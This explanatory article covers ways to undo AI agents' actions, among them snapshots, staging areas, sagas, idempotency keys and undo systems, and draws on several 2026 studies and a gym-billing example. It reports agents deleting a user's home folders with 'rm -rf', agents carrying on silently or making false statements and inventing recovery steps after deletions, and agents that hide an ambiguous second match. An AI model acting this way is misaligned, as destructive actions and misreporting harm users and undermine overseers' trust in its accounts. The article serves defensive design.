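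A *snapshot* saves everything in a system at one moment. Restoring it can erase work that people have done since. If the gym restored its six-day-old backup to correct a few totals, it would lose six days of everyone else's payment records.

Waghmare and Sufi tested ways to undo an agent's edit to a small text file after someone had made a later edit. Restoring the whole snapshot from before the agent's edit erased the later edit in all eight cases. A merge, which removes only the agent's edit, worked in the four cases where the two edits were in different paragraphs. In the other four, where both edits were on the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

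A *dry run* shows what an action would do without doing it, for example by listing the files a cleanup would delete. With a *staging area*, the agent makes its changes in a separate place, and the real files stay unchanged until someone accepts the result.

*Delayed sending* leaves time for checks. If the gym holds its statements for a week and checks them daily, it catches 99% of the errors that each check has a 50% chance of catching, but only 13% of those with a 2% chance.

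*Gradual release* limits how many people a mistake can reach. The gym could use its new billing function for 5% of members before extending it to everyone. But mistakes can take longer to surface in a small group. If the gym makes one refund a day, a random 5% group will average one every 20 days, so the gym should pick a trial group that includes people who are due refunds.

Once an action has affected the outside world, people may still be able to offset it with a *compensating action*. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described a systematic way to do this, called a *saga*, which divides a long job into steps and pairs each step with one that compensates for it. If a step fails, the software compensates for the completed steps in reverse order. Suppose a gym signs up a new member by reserving a locker, charging a card and booking an introductory class. If the class is full,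 the software refunds the charge and then releases the locker.

Compensating for an action, such as refunding a charge, can leave traces, since the charge might have caused an overdraft fee before the refund arrived. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that some effects cannot be compensated at all, and that compensation becomes harder when several agents work at once because undoing one agent's actions may require coordination with the others. A saga also starts compensation only after a visible failure, so a silent error does not trigger it.

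### Why a restored agent may act twice

Restoring an agent to an earlier state removes its memory of everything it has done since, but the effects on other services remain. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that transfers $500 to Bob, crashes, and returns to a state saved just before the transfer. The agent has no memory of the payment, so it pays Bob again.

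Ordinary software prevents duplicate actions with an *idempotency key*, a label sent with a request so that the service can recognize a repeat and ignore it. This works only if the program sends the same label both times. A restored agent writes its request again and may create a new label, so a bank, for example, would treat the repeat as a new transfer. In a test with simulated services, Zheng and colleagues found duplicate actions in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one.

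Agents can also repeat an action when a confirmation gets lost. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 12 tasks, such as renewing a subscription, and withheld the service's reply after the action succeeded. Agents that simply tried again duplicated the effect in 53% of trials. Idempotency keys, which mark a retry as the same request, lowered this only to 45% because just three of the 12 services recognized them. Those three produced no duplicates. The agents ran on two small models, but the keys would not have worked at the other nine services with any model.

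Developers can't assume that the software around an agent will prevent repeated actions. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested five frameworks for building agents, and no two handled interrupted runs the same way. According to the documentation for one of them, CrewAI, a restored run will not repeat completed work, but in Khan's tests it did.

An agent restored to an earlier state may repeat an action it has already completed, such as a bank transfer. Designers can guard against this by keeping a record of completed actions that restoring the agent does not affect, and having software check it before repeating any action. The agent can also ask the bank whether the first transfer went through. Sah and colleagues found that this kind of check made recovery substantially safer after a lost confirmation.

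### Systems that give agents an undo

Researchers worked on reversibility before language-model agents became common. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites a 2019 method that penalized agents for making some states of their environment unreachable. It also cites a 2021 method by Grinsztajn and colleagues in which an agent learned from the order of events which actions were hard to reverse. GoEX, a 2024 prototype from the University of California, Berkeley, let language models act first and let people undo or contain the results afterward.

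*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* introduces YoloFS, which stages every change an agent makes to files, takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files changed. The agent can return to any snapshot, but only the user can make the changes permanent.

YoloFS lets an AI agent undo its changes and lets the user reject them. It was tested with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code recognized the danger in only one task. With it, Claude Code noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted the changes as normal, for example when an installation overwrote the project's settings, but the user could still reject them.

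With this protection, reading and writing speeds stayed within about 2% of an ordinary filesystem's. On 112 routine file tasks, users had to answer 0.4 requests per task on average, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone.

The hidden damage was easy to spot, because the projects had at most 41 lines of code and files disappeared from them. The gym's refund mistake would be an edit to the billing file, which everyone expected to change, so the agent would have no reason to undo it. The original files stay untouched only until the user accepts the result, and the user may miss the mistake too.

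*Cordon* (2026) groups an agent's steps into transactions that the software can undo as a unit. Undoing a transaction took a median of about 4 milliseconds. Agents also processed 24% to 28% less text, partly because Cordon stopped some unsafe runs early.

Other systems rely on compensating actions, which undo the effects of earlier actions. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM (2025) has a model write these while it plans the work. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) has developers declare how to undo each action and uses a log to run the undo steps in the right order, so it doesn't rely on the model to work out how to recover from a failure.

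*AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent and its environment together but keeps notes on earlier attempts. Without these notes, a restored agent may follow the same bad plan again. This risk is one reason Wang and colleagues judged that restoring was enough in only 35 of 95 runs.

Most of these results come from controlled tests. Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, searched for public evidence of recovery in real work and found 128 reports about coding agents and similar systems. Recovery was complete in 19 reports, partial in 54, unsuccessful in 45 and unclear in the rest. Undoing the agent's changes led to a full recovery in one of 15 reports. None of the 38 systems in practical use offered a way to compensate for an agent's actions in outside services.

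Most of the evidence comes from public bug trackers, where people write when something breaks, so these figures are not failure rates. The reports are more useful for showing how undo goes wrong. One user of the coding agent Aider undid a bad edit and lost their own unrecorded work with it. In another agent, Kilo Code, the undo command reversed the main agent's edits but not those of its helper agents. Logs had the best results, with seven full recoveries and no outright failures in 25 reports, because they let people work out what had happened and repair the damage.

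### The deleted home folders

Discovering a mistake early does not help if there is no earlier state to restore. Hapuarachchi describes a user who asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, to set up a new project. When a package installation got stuck, the user clicked "allow always", then watched the agent run a command that deleted their home folders.

The mistake surfaced almost immediately, but there was almost no time to undo it because the command, "rm -rf", deletes files without moving them to the trash. The user could count on recovering only files with copies elsewhere, such as in a backup or an online repository. A staging area would have left the real folders in place until the user reviewed the change.

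Someone who was not watching might have learned about the deletion much later, and the agent might not have told them. Among the reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that describe the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68%, apologized in 21%, and made false statements, including invented recovery steps, in 11%. After a deletion, people should therefore check the backups themselves before believing an agent's account of what is recoverable.

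### What undo cannot fix

One objection is that an easy undo makes agents less careful. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, found some support for this. They gave agents requests such as canceling "the flight reservation for Sophia Silva", when the search results showed one reservation but gave a total of two. Agents that had held back when the cancellation was irreversible acted more often when the tool was labeled as reversible.

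Acting first can be reasonable when a mistake is easy to reverse, but the user has to know there may be something to reverse. Of the 12 agents that acted in the main version of this test, 11 mentioned the other match in at most half of the runs in which they acted. These were all older models, and the researchers did not repeat the undo test with the newest ones. Software could automatically show the user "canceled one of two matching reservations" beside an undo button while the cancellation can still be reversed.

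Reversible steps can also add up to an irreversible result. Suppose an agent saves space by keeping the gym's backups for one day instead of 30, a setting the gym can easily change back. The agent then updates every member's record, which the gym can undo from a backup. If someone finds an error in the update a week later, the backups needed to undo it are gone. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* similarly notes that a series of individually permitted actions can have a result that nobody would permit.

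A classifier that evaluates one action at a time will miss these combinations. Waghmare and Sufi's software handles one of them by treating a message to an outside address as irreversible if the agent has already read data in the same session. The gym could require approval for any action that shortens an undo window, including changes to backups, logs and version history.

The last objection is that some useful work, such as emailing a customer or paying a supplier, can't be undone. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it should have beforehand.

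*Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that the order of the work matters too, because an early irreversible step limits which corrections are possible later. An agent can do all the reversible work first and leave the irreversible step until the checks have run. The gym's agent could prepare every statement as a draft, wait for the nightly comparison with the card company's records, and send them the next morning. If the comparison exposed the refund error on Thursday night, the gym could correct the drafts before any member saw a wrong total.
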